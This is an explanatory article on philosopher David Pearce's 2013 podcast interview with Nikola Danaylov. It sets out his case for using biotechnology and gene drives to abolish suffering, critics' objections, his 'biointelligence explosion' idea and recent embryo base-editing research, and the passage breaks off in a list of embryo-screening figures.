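# David Pearce on Singularity 1 on 1: the hedonistic imperative and superintelligence

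## What was the interview, and what did Pearce and Danaylov discuss?

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that people should use biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life, including animals. He co-founded one of the main organisations of transhumanism, a movement whose members believe people can and should use technology to change the human condition fundamentally, for instance by ending ageing or raising intelligence. On 15 October 2013, the Toronto podcaster Nikola Danaylov published an 85-minute conversation with him titled "Transhumanist Philosopher David Pearce: Give Up Eating Meat!" It appeared on *Singularity 1 on 1*, a series about artificial intelligence and the human future that is now called *Singularity.FM*.

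Danaylov, who signs his posts "Socrates", posted audio and video of the interview but no transcript. His show notes, *Transhumanist Philosopher David Pearce* (Socrates, 2013), list the topics of the conversation and quote two short definitions of transhumanism from Pearce. The other positions below come from Pearce's writings and from interviews he gave to other people, some of them years later, so he may have put them differently to Danaylov.

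### The two speakers

Nine years after the podcast, Pearce told his life story to the philosopher Clifford Sosis in *What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?* (Sosis and Pearce, 2022). He described growing up in a Surrey village among vegetarians and pacifists. His parents and all four grandparents ate no meat, and an uncle went to prison rather than serve in the armed forces. Pearce won a scholarship to study politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford but never finished the degree. He has no academic post, and he hinted to Sosis that he had supported himself through internet domain names.

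Pearce made his name with *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he wrote in about six weeks in 1995 and put on the web himself because he assumed his views were unpublishable. He had recently started taking selegiline, a drug he credits with lifting the melancholia of his youth. The title alludes to Immanuel Kant and is a little misleading, since Pearce is a celibate teetotaller and the text doesn't advocate a life of indulgence. He would have preferred to call it "Our Moral Obligation to Use Biotechnology to Abolish Suffering throughout the Living World", but thought that was less catchy.

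A postgraduate named Nick Bostrom read the manifesto and emailed Pearce some objections. Bostrom later helped found the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The two met, and in 1998 set up the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. They never agreed on fundamentals. By Pearce's account, Bostrom thinks life is basically good and found the idea of fixing wild animal suffering "pretty crazy", while Pearce thinks reality itself is basically evil.

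Danaylov came to the subject from political science. He was born in Bulgaria, took degrees at the University of Toronto and York University, and has recorded more than 300 long interviews since 2009, according to his site, Singularity Weblog. His guests include the linguist Noam Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1*, where he was the guest, Danaylov (2016) discussed dialectical questioning, a method that suits his pen name, Socrates, and why he prefers a long "anti-TED-type format".

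### Philosophy and animals

The first topic on Danaylov's list is Pearce's view that philosophy is mostly a matter of temperament. Pearce's own history lends this some support. He told Sosis that at four or five he rescued injured ants and dried-out worms from the garden path, and that he grew into a melancholic, introspective child with no close friends. A critic could object that if temperament determines philosophy, Pearce's bleak view of existence may be a symptom of depression and a poor guide to the world. His biography only partly supports this objection. He fixed on the problem of suffering as an unhappy teenager, but his mood had lifted by the time he wrote the manifesto, and he still held the bleak view.

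Pearce and Danaylov then discussed utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best effects on the well-being of everyone it affects. Danaylov describes Pearce as a utilitarian. Elsewhere Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian, meaning that he sees reducing suffering as the only or the overriding moral aim. In an interview for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary (Pearce and Joy, 2025, *The Hedonistic Imperative*), the interviewer put a stricter label to him, "lexical negative utilitarian". "Lexical" here means that happiness counts only when choosing between outcomes with equal suffering, so no amount of happiness can make up for more suffering.

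The episode takes its title from veganism. Danaylov sums up Pearce's position as two duties: people must avoid cruelty to animals within human society, and they or their posthuman descendants must also relieve the suffering of wild animals. Changing what people eat can meet most of the first duty but does almost nothing for the second, since gazelles would still suffer when lions kill them. Pearce does not rely on persuasion alone to change farming, either. He spoke at the H+ Summit, a transhumanist conference at Harvard, and an unsympathetic report in The New Atlantis describes his first big project as ending the slaughter of farm animals, with laboratory-grown meat for people who would not become vegetarians.

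All this depends on which creatures can suffer, and the two men discussed how to define and measure sentience, the capacity to have experiences. In posts collected on his website, HedWeb (2026), Pearce argues that even the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, has a small mind of its own. His evidence is that the worm shares opioid receptors and chemical messengers such as serotonin and dopamine with other animals, and that it seeks out morphine and avoids harm. He thinks the simplest evolutionary hypothesis is that feeling comes with this shared machinery. His argument infers sentience from kinship and does not measure it. A sceptic can reply that a chemical reward system might steer a worm without the worm feeling anything, and Pearce concedes that nobody yet knows how unified experience arises in a nervous system.

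### Two definitions of transhumanism

The two lines that Danaylov said he would take away from the conversation were these:

- "Technical solution to an ethical problem."
- "The use of technology to overcome biological limitations."

Pearce's line about biological limitations is close to the standard account of transhumanism, and he seems to reuse it. His speaker biography for a 2023 conference, CoinDesk's *David Pearce*, has almost the same words. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More, the philosopher who gave the modern movement its name in a 1990 essay, quotes the definition from the Transhumanist FAQ, which several members of the movement wrote together. By this definition, transhumanists hold that "fundamentally improving the human condition" through applied reason is possible and desirable, especially through technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual,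 physical and psychological capacities.

Pearce's version is shorter and looser. Read literally, it covers spectacles and vaccines, which the FAQ excludes with the words "fundamentally" and "greatly". It also omits the word "human", perhaps only for brevity, but the omission suits his aims because the limits he most wants to remove, such as the capacity for agony, are found in mice and fish as well as people.

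"Technical solution to an ethical problem" is the more personal of the two definitions. The FAQ starts from capacities that people might gain, while Pearce starts from suffering, the ethical problem he wants technology to solve. Under Pearce's definition, someone who didn't care about longer life or higher intelligence could still be a transhumanist.

It also invites an obvious objection, which Danaylov later published. In January 2021 he interviewed Matthew Cole, a vegan sociologist at the Open University, and they discussed *The Hedonistic Imperative* among other topics. Cole distrusts technical fixes that take the place of moral reform. In *Our Future, AI and Veganism*, Danaylov (2024) repeated Cole's warning that whenever "technology tries to stand in for ethics, we do ourselves a disservice". He had earlier picked the same passage as his favourite quotation from the Cole interview, as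 he had picked Pearce's nearly opposite line in 2013. Cole's point is a good one about animal farming, which people could stop tomorrow without any invention. It applies much less to chronic pain or predation, because people could not remove either by behaving better.

Danaylov also lists a discussion of why philosophy has largely ignored transhumanism. One reason is that the movement developed outside universities. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but by More's account he never developed it into a philosophical position. In the 1990s, More and his colleagues developed their ideas through their own essays, statements of principles and conferences. Pearce was unimpressed by the philosophy he met at Oxford, where he felt the lingering influence of Ludwig Wittgenstein's dictum that philosophy "leaves everything as it is", a view at odds with the transhumanist desire to change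 a great deal. Still, Pearce told Sosis that he had not really tried to publish the manifesto by conventional means, so academic philosophers had little opportunity to notice it.

### Suffering, killing and Buddhism

Pearce and Danaylov next discussed the ideas Pearce is known for. The abolitionist project is his programme for removing the biological basis of involuntary suffering, mainly by genetic change. The hedonistic imperative is the moral claim behind it, that we ought to use technology to end suffering in all sentient life. Pearce wants "gradients of bliss" rather than uniform ecstasy, so that better and worse feelings still guide behaviour but even the worst are pleasant.

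Danaylov and Pearce also discussed whether killing other people can be permissible under extreme circumstances. This is an awkward question for a negative utilitarian, because a world with nobody in it contains no suffering. Pearce told Sosis that he would, "fancifully", press an OFF button that ended all life, but added that the practical answer to suffering is to reform the genome, and that he was not plotting Armageddon. That thought experiment is about everyone at once, so we can't infer from it what he would say about killing one person to spare many others.

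Like Pearce, Buddhists put suffering at the centre of their thinking. They seek release from it through understanding and practice, and many consider even happy states unsatisfactory because they pass. Pearce doubts that impermanence makes bliss unsatisfactory, and in a 2026 post on HedWeb he asks whether people merely have that intuition. He also remarks that anyone who invokes the Buddha in public can expect to be told they have misunderstood Buddhism. He expects science to make any experience below "hedonic zero", the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant, physiologically impossible. Our descendants might then be unable to feel dissatisfied by change.

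### The singularity

The list ends with Pearce's "take on the technological singularity", mind uploading and a quantum theory of consciousness. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to improve itself and change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow or predict.

The core of the idea is an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first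 ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The argument leaves open how fast the process would go. It accelerates if each improvement makes the next one easier, but it may slow down or stall if each gain is harder to find than the last. The American AI theorist Yudkowsky starts his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* from Good's passage and treats this as a question of returns on investment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

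Eliezer Yudkowsky also helped to found the organisation that has done most to turn Good's idea into a research programme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. He set it up in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, the year of Pearce's interview, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Until 2006 its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to tax filings cited in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI now describes its work as research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, and it admits that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

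Good's reasoning applies to any mind that could redesign minds, including a biological one. Pearce (2012) had applied it to humans a year before he spoke to Danaylov. "The Biointelligence Explosion", his chapter in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, describes humans rewriting their own genes and brains with the help of AI. Danaylov's notes do not use the phrase "biointelligence explosion", so it is uncertain how much of the chapter came up in the interview.

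Mind uploading would mean copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. According to More, most transhumanists think this is possible in principle because they are functionalists, who identify a mental state by what it does and think any physical system doing the same job would have the same state. On this view, if synthetic parts gradually replaced someone's neurons and kept the same functions, the same mind might continue. Pearce disagrees with most of his movement on this because he holds that a classical digital computer can never be a subject of experience.

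Pearce's reasons involve physics, which is presumably why the Hameroff/Penrose model came up. The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose propose that consciousness depends on quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and Pearce has his own quantum theory of consciousness.

### After the broadcast

Three days later the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank where Pearce was a fellow, reposted Danaylov's notes. The repost, IEET's *Singularity 1 on 1* (2013), has the same topics and two definitions. Its one-line summary reads "from Utilitarianism to animal rights", with no mention of superintelligence.

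Danaylov shared the episode again on social media in 2026. He asked whether ending suffering might be "an engineering problem" rather than just a dream, which is close to the definition he had liked thirteen years earlier, and wrote that Pearce "has staked his life on it". Pearce copied the post into his 2026 page on HedWeb. Below it, he wrote that freedom of choice matters, but that he expects talk of optional suffering to sound as fanciful one day as talk of "optional migraines" does now.

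## Can biotechnology end suffering, and should it?

Pearce made his case at length in *The Hedonistic Imperative* in 1995. He condensed it in *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), which he adapted from talks at Oxford University and a happiness conference. Both texts follow the same argument from biology to ethics:

1. Suffering exists because it helped our ancestors reproduce. Fear, jealousy and pain pushed them towards behaviour that spread their genes, however bad it felt.
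2. Good and bad events change a person's mood only for a while. Feedback in the brain then returns it to a personal level, the hedonic set-point. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, and because of it, wealth and political reform cannot end suffering.
3. Twin studies show that set-points are partly heritable.
4. Biotechnology will let people change the genes responsible.
5. People can therefore remove suffering, and they ought to.

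The second step is the weakest. Pearce says that six months after an accident that paralyses all four limbs, people are typically about as happy as they were before it. He also says there is no evidence that people given eternal youth and unlimited wealth would feel much better on average than hunter-gatherers did, but he admits that this is hard to prove and relies on indirect signs such as suicide rates. He concedes that prolonged stress can lower a set-point. If so, circumstances matter more than his argument suggests, and a government that ends a war may protect people's set-points as well as their moods. But Pearce needs only the narrower claim that no reform could keep everyone above hedonic zero all the time, and this objection doesn't refute it. Most people would still sometimes be bored or depressed in a recreated Garden of Eden.

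Pearce treats inborn happiness levels and the hedonic treadmill as a reason to change human genes. The philosopher Liszka (2005), in *Why Happiness is of Marginal Value in Ethical Decision-Making*, instead treated them as a serious problem for any ethics based on maximising happiness.

Pearce argues last that people should end suffering if they can. He points out that someone with a hand on a hot stove needs no argument for moving it. He adds that nothing in physics makes "me" or "now" special, so agony should be just as urgent when it is someone else's. He also holds that once people can prevent suffering, they are responsible for allowing it. He admits that this isn't a strict deduction, but he thinks the badness of pain is an objective fact that anyone in pain can recognise. A critic could accept all of this and still weigh suffering against other evils, such as coercion or ecological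 collapse.

### Moving the scale

Pearce wants to keep the hedonic treadmill, at least for the foreseeable future, but raise the level of happiness to which it returns people. Suppose Maya's feelings range from -5 to +5, where zero is neutral, and a genetic change adds 10 to each.

| Maya's experience | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toothache | -5 | +5 |
| Missed train | -1 | +9 |
| Quiet evening | +1 | +11 |
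| Dinner with friends | +5 | +15 |

The order of Maya's experiences and the gaps between them haven't changed. Dinner is still 10 points better than toothache, so she still has a reason to see a dentist, but her worst state now feels as good as her best one used to. Pearce calls these differences "gradients of bliss". In a 2026 post on HedWeb, he compared them to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasurable throughout.

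Wireheading, the direct electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, would put every row of the table at +15, so Maya would have no reason to prefer dinner to toothache. Rats with such electrodes spend days pressing a lever to stimulate themselves and neglect food and sleep. Pearce considers wireheading a legitimate choice for an individual but a bad plan for a species, because it destroys sensitivity to the environment and "wireheads" don't want to raise children.

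The example assumes, among other things, that behaviour depends on the differences between feelings and not on their absolute level. Pearce supports this by pointing to lifelong depressives, some of whom are guided by differences between bad states and worse ones. But he also says that low mood leads to helplessness and that high mood strengthens motivation, so the level must matter too. A large upward shift might therefore change Maya's choices, perhaps towards mania, with its grandiosity and poor judgement. Pearce's best answer is that "hyperthymic" people, who are unusually happy all their lives without being manic, tend to be energetic and productive. They show that a raised set-point can work, though not that one far beyond the present human range would.

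The gaps also have to stay wide. If toothache moved to +14 and dinner stayed at +15, dinner would still rank higher, but Maya might not bother with the dentist.

Even if the shift raised every experience by exactly 10 points, some of Maya's decisions would change. Before the shift, she would rather be unconscious, at zero, than feel an operation at -5. Afterwards the operation would feel like +5, so she might decline the anaesthetic. Her choices between experiences of different lengths could also change. Two hours at -1 add up to -2, which is worse than one hour at +1. After the shift, the two hours add up to 18 and the single hour to only 11. The shift is sure to preserve her ranking only when she compares waking experiences of equal length.

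### The woman who felt no pain

Pearce's favourite living evidence is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with an unusually high set-point. Her doctors described her anonymously in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019). She came to a hospital in Inverness at 66 for a normally painful thumb operation. Afterwards she rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol, even when the nerve block had worn off. She had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her flesh. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, not even in a recent road accident.

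The team found two genetic differences. Cameron has a common variant of the gene *FAAH*, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical in the body. She also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA nearby, including the start of a previously uncharacterised gene that the team named *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the blood of four controls. Her son, who inherited the deletion but not the variant, feels somewhat less pain than most people.

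The common variant does much less by itself. The review *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* covers a study of more than 900 women having breast cancer surgery. The 72 women with two copies of the variant were less sensitive to cold pain than the others, but they still felt pain.

Four years later, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues made the same deletion in human kidney cells, which cut *FAAH* activity by about half (*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, 2023). This is good evidence that the deletion affects the enzyme, but it doesn't explain Cameron's whole temperament. In her skin cells, 797 genes were at least twice as active as in four other women's, and 348 were less than half as active. With only one patient, nobody can tell how many of these differences come from the deletion.

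Attempts to get the same effect with drugs have gone badly. No drug that blocks the FAAH enzyme has reached the clinic, according to Mikaeili and colleagues. One failed to relieve pain from knee arthritis in a major trial, and another caused a fatal brain reaction that researchers later traced to its effects on targets other than FAAH.

Cameron's case supports Pearce's programme better than any drug does, but she has had problems too. She has long-standing memory lapses and often loses words mid-sentence. Her hip degenerated severely without causing her pain before surgeons replaced it. Pearce told Joy that people like Cameron deserve systematic study for "non-obvious pitfalls".

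### Pain as a warning

Mutations in the gene *SCN9A* show what can happen when pain disappears and nothing replaces it. The gene codes for a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to send signals. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) traced complete painlessness in three families from northern Pakistan to mutations that disable this channel. The first case was a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof, according to HealthDay's *Rare gene mutation removes all ability to feel pain*.

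*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) described three Bedouin sisters aged 15, 5 and 3 with the same condition. All three had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth, and had deformed limbs from old fractures and bone infections. A British girl broke a bone in her foot at four, and doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, so weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray. By five, she had learned through reasoning not to bite her fingers. Knowledge can evidently provide some of the protection that pain does, but it didn't enable her to detect the broken bone.

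Pearce has two replies to the objection that pain is a useful warning. People could keep the signal but change how it feels, as in Maya's case, or they could let devices detect damage for them. He notes that a robot can avoid acid without feeling agony, so avoiding harm does not always require suffering. But Cameron and the *SCN9A* families have mostly lost the warning, whereas Pearce wants to convert it into a less pleasant form of bliss. The closest example in these cases may be Cameron's response to Scotch bonnet chillies, which gave her only a brief "pleasant glow", but that is far from a burn that feels good and still makes someone pull their hand away.

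A broken *SCN9A* gene does not prevent every kind of pain. *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who had felt no pain since birth but developed symptoms she called pain after having a baby, apparently from nerve damage. The mutation doesn't improve mood either, and many people with it have no sense of smell.

Pearce once suggested on a philosophy forum that choosing benign versions of two genes, *SCN9A* and *COMT*, would greatly improve a child's chances of a happy, pain-free life. By 2026 his list on HedWeb had grown to "a dozen or so genes", including *SCN9A*, *FAAH*, *FAAH-OUT* and *BDNF*. He thinks changing them could "defang and even trivialise unpleasant experience".

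Pearce concedes four large difficulties. Many genes affect mood, most of them slightly. A single gene often does several jobs, as the lost sense of smell shows. Genes also act during development, so an edit that helps an adult might harm an embryo. Their effects also depend on the environment. A fifth difficulty is that the genes on his list interact, so engineers could not simply add up a dozen separate benefits. *BDNF*, for example, was about ten times as active in Cameron's skin cells as in the controls', possibly because of her *FAAH-OUT* deletion. Individual cases show that a few genes can dramatically affect pain and perhaps anxiety, but nobody has shown that a combination would keep a person above hedonic zero for a whole life.

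### Farms, predators and gene drives

Pearce's ethical argument extends to other animals, because if agony is bad whoever feels it, it is bad in a pig. He argues that the animals people farm and kill have the same capacity to suffer as human babies and toddlers, and that the abuse of a pig should trouble us as much as the abuse of a toddler. The podcast title's call to give up meat follows from this argument.

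Pearce's hopes for laboratory-grown meat rest on what he called in 2007 the "Principle of Weak Benevolence", which says that most people will choose the kinder option if it costs them almost nothing. For example, he said most shoppers would pay a penny more for free-range eggs, but sales fall sharply when the difference is 20 pence. Cheap, tasty cultured meat would let people make the kinder choice at almost no extra cost. He expected it within a few decades, but by 2025 he was calling its progress towards supermarkets "painfully slow".

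Pearce thinks people owe wild animals the same care they owe small children. He would use contraception to control their numbers and genetic change to end predation and reduce their pain.

In 1995, Pearce did not foresee the most powerful tool for this, the gene drive. Normally, an animal with one copy of an edited gene passes it to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself into the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can spread through a wild population even if the trait makes survival or reproduction slightly harder. Pearce had once expected humans to free themselves from suffering first and sea creatures to be freed last, but he told Joy that gene drives might reverse that order. Small, fast-breeding marine animals could come first, because a drive needs many generations to spread.

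The same power makes the ecological risk serious. A drive that worked as intended could still remove a predator and leave its prey to multiply and starve, and a flawed one might be impossible to recall. Pearce replies that people can manage fertility as well as predation, and can first test cruelty-free ecosystems in closed artificial biospheres. He acknowledges that such trials are "still wholly theoretical". In a 2009 guest post he admitted glossing over many pitfalls and said a cruelty-free world would be worth them, but nobody can know that without knowing how much harm they would do. The risk is a reason not to release drives soon, but not a reason to avoid research in sealed environments.

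### Would it be better to end all life?

Pearce applies his negative utilitarianism strictly. He would not let one child suffer in a basement to keep the whole city of Omelas joyful, an example he takes from a story by Ursula Le Guin.

Critics of this view make the world-destroyer argument, which says that if suffering is all that counts, someone who could painlessly destroy all life ought to do it. Most people find that conclusion monstrous. Pearce largely accepts it, as his remark about the OFF button shows. His defence is that no such button exists and that talking about one drives away the allies he needs. These practical points may settle what to do now, but they give no principled reason to leave the button alone if someone invented it.

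His second defence is that a negative utilitarian should want paradise engineering, the design of lives far happier than any today, because even faint disappointment counts as suffering and only a wonderful life would contain none. This is a reason to make surviving people very happy, but not a reason for them to exist, because an empty world contains no disappointment either. He also points out that classical utilitarians, who count pleasure as well as pain, face a version of the same problem, since they might have to destroy a happy civilisation to turn its matter into something that feels even more pleasure.

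Pearce worries that all this distracts from the abolitionist project, which he thinks people can support for other reasons. Classical utilitarians want more happiness and less pain, and Buddhists seek release from suffering. Believers in a merciful God could hardly call it wrong to wish all creatures well. For everyone else, he quotes Shakespeare's line that no philosopher could "endure the toothache patiently" to argue that even people who value art or justice put relief first when they are in severe pain.

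Pearce is right about the worst suffering, and people don't have to be utilitarians to want to cure cluster headaches. The case for abolishing every state below hedonic zero is weaker without his ethics. Someone who values friendship might want to feel real grief when a friend dies, and would find it disturbing to be at +5 on his scale during the funeral. Pearce would say that grief can keep its functional role without the misery. People who think the misery is part of loving someone would still see this as a loss, and his appeal to toothache doesn't address their objection.

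### *Brave New World* and consent

In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, a state breeds its citizens in castes and keeps them docile with a drug called soma. Many readers think Pearce's vision would lead to the same future. He replies that Huxley's citizens have a shallow, opiated contentment, while people with richer dopamine function, like today's hyperthymics, tend to find more things worth doing. Richer feelings need not change anyone's tastes either, so someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still prefer him.

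This addresses docility but not control. Pearce says he wants to end involuntary suffering and stresses freedom of choice. But he wrote in 1995 that future societies might outlaw the deliberate creation of minds like ours, and he told Joy that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired". He recognises that genomes that produce suffering will persist unless all prospective parents edit their children's genes. As long as some parents refuse, abolishing all suffering therefore conflicts with reproductive freedom, and he has not said clearly which should take priority.

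Unborn children cannot consent to gene editing. Pearce answers that they don't consent to ordinary conception either, which he calls "genetic roulette". He considers all reproduction an experiment and argues that parents who choose genes carefully are at least trying to improve the odds. This is a fair reply on consent, but ordinary conception has a long record, while a new combination of edits would be untested and a mistake could pass to later generations.

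Medical history also supports Pearce against critics who call suffering natural or good for character. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that the nineteenth-century obstetrician Charles Meigs considered labour pains "most desirable", and that a New York medical journal published the view in 1847 that pain was vital to surgery. Those doctors were wrong, and today's defenders of sadness may be wrong in the same way. Anaesthesia was easier to accept than Pearce's proposal, though, because it wears off after a few hours.

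### Critics who share his aim

The most useful criticism comes from people who agree with Pearce that suffering matters most. Brian Tomasik, an American writer on the ethics of suffering, credits *The Hedonistic Imperative* with setting the direction of his life. His essay *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative* (Tomasik, 2016) explains why he nevertheless works on other things.

Tomasik would rather influence the values and politics of the future than develop happier genes, mainly because he expects machines to replace biological life within a few centuries. If those machines can suffer, there could be so many of them that their total suffering would far exceed that of all animals. Pearce denies that digital computers can feel anything, but Tomasik replies that even a small chance of being wrong matters when so many minds could suffer. Even if Pearce is right, machines or their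 makers may control what happens to animals.

He also doubts that gradients of bliss would last. Evolution produced both pleasure and pain, so the capacity to suffer may be a competitive advantage, and people who kept it could outcompete those who gave it up. Pearce expects the opposite, because parents will choose their children's genes and most want happy children. But he admits that many parents are also ambitious. If a little misery made children more successful, some parents would choose it. The worked example assumes that Maya does as well after the shift as before, but no experiment has tested this over a lifetime, let alone over generations.

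Tomasik thinks human happiness needs little extra help, since rich people already pay for it and drug companies look for treatments. He thinks the high-tech plan for animals is politically hopeless. People still argue about using gene drives against mosquitoes, even though doing so could save over a million human lives a year, so he can't imagine them taking similar risks to help insects. He would rather reduce the number of wild animals by encouraging human activities that already shrink their habitats. Many conservationists would find that more repugnant than Pearce's plan, and Tomasik's proposal depends on the assumption that most small wild animals have lives not worth living.

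In *Priorities for reducing suffering*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding agrees with Pearce that minimising suffering should be the overriding aim, but thinks campaigners should concentrate on the worst possible futures, much as a tax collector seeking the most revenue focuses on the rich. He also cites studies suggesting that people who have suffered become more empathetic, which would make compassion a better target for gene editing than happiness.

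Vinding considers one possible reply, that people tolerate suffering because they think nothing can be done about it, and that technical blueprints would change their minds. Pearce's record gives this some support, since his vision of a blissful future drew both Tomasik and Vinding into the subject. Vinding answers that people already know how to end factory farming without gene editing, yet most of them still pay for it.

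## Could enhanced humans reach superintelligence before machines do?

Tomasik puts little effort into raising happiness through genetics because he expects machines to replace biological life. Pearce expects living minds to keep up with machines by redesigning themselves. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes a slow way and a fast way of doing this.

The slow way is to enhance children genetically. Parents would first screen their embryos, later have genes repaired and improved, and finally have new genes designed from scratch. Each generation would be more intelligent than the last and would design the next. Pearce thinks this would eventually produce superintelligence, but over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which he says is too slow to count as a "Biosingularity".

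The fast way is the biointelligence explosion proper, and it works through people who are already alive. "Biohackers" would edit their own genes, starting with single genes and moving on to hundreds. The loop runs roughly like this:

1. A biohacker feeds genetic data into "narrow" AI, meaning software that does one kind of task well, and simulates many possible edits.
2. The biohacker makes the most promising edit to their own body.
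3. If it works, they think a little better, so they can improve the software and choose a better second edit.
4. They go round again, and the gains compound.

Only a few participants would need to understand the genetic code, since everyone else could use simple tools that those few had built. Pearce expected this "later this century", along with brain implants, neurons grown from stem cells and larger skulls.

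The copy on his website is still dated 2012, but Pearce has since added sentences praising CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen place. He makes the same forecast in the printed passages without mentioning CRISPR.

### One edit leads to another

Pearce's own example shows how hard the second step would be. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that helps brain cells strengthen their connections. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the experiment might therefore want a second edit, such as a low-pain version of the pain gene *SCN9A*, and that edit could have side effects too. Pearce admits that the factors to consider "soon snowball", and trusts "heavy-duty computer software" to keep track of them.

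The software would have to track many possible interactions between edited genes. Ten genes form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting groups of three.

The mice are also poor evidence for the fast route. They were transgenic, so their brains developed with the extra gene, whereas an adult biohacker would be changing a brain that had already developed. Pearce expected that machines would soon be able to load new genes into 100,000 cells at a time. At that rate, treating all of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 860,000 batches. Other methods may reach more cells at once, but nobody has used one to make a healthy adult more intelligent.

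Testing is another difficulty. Pearce concedes that proper trials would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject them. He expects biohackers to go ahead anyway, with some "personal tragedies". Skipping the trials would save time but make repeated self-improvement harder, because each round depends on knowing whether the last edit worked. Without a control group, someone who feels cleverer after editing their own brain may be mistaking a better mood for greater intelligence.

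The same volume includes a reply by the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, who compares biohacking to debugging. Toyota's engineers missed a rare fault in the Prius's brakes, although their job was to make sure brakes never fail, and a human being is far more complicated than a car. In the 1980s, roboticists tried to build intelligence by stacking layers of behaviour. Each new layer disrupted the ones below, and by about the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the project. Nourbakhsh suspects that biohackers would spend all their time undoing earlier edits.

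He also points out that Pearce's simulations would need an "Everything Engine", a model accurate enough to show how an edited person would behave. Building one would take as big a leap in computing as the machine singularity. Nourbakhsh thought that believing in either leap required faith, and called the state of AI in 2012 discouraging. His scepticism about computing has aged badly, though his worry about side effects has held up much better.

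### Editing and screening embryos

The biggest technical advance since Pearce wrote is base editing. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, while a base editor nicks one strand and changes a single chemical letter. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a Columbia University comparison of the two methods in human embryos. The team targeted *PCSK9*, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin. Cutting both strands often broke the chromosomes at the target. After base editing, the target chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells the team checked.

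The editing was less consistent. When the team injected the editor as a protein, 61% of 77 cells had the *PCSK9* change in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one copy and 16% had it in neither. Seven of nine early embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells carried different versions of the edit. When the team supplied the editor as RNA instead, none of 19 embryos got past the first few cell divisions.

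*Nature* has since published the study. Its first author says many safety questions remain before any clinical use (*A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*, a 2026 press release from IOCB Prague, one of the institutes involved). The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha said he would "not call it a breakthrough" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, Scientific American). Pearce was delighted by the news and wrote on HedWeb that he looked forward to "a base-edited biosphere".

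In a second *Nature* paper, published on 25 June and summarised by Nature Asia (2026), researchers used base editing to show that the gene *NANOG* is essential to the human embryo. Experiments like this could supply the knowledge that Pearce's software would need, but only one gene at a time.

In 2025 doctors used a custom-made base editor to edit the genes of a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder, and the baby recovered, according to The New York Times (2026). This is the closest anyone has come to Pearce's fast route, but repairing one broken gene is much easier than improving a healthy brain, because doctors know what the working gene looks like.

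Intelligence depends on many DNA variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers predict it with polygenic scores, which add up these effects. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, report that such scores explain up to 11% of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. But parents who screen embryos are choosing between siblings. In a British study of 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins, the team found that only about half of the scores' predictive power held within families. The rest came from differences between families, largely in social and economic status.

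These figures allow a rough estimate of what screening can do:

- The best of ten embryos will typically score about 1.54 standard deviations above the average of the batch.
- Siblings' scores vary only about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people.
- Within families, each standard deviation of score goes with roughly 0.17 to 0.23 standard deviations of ability, depending on how one halves the 11%.
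- One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points.

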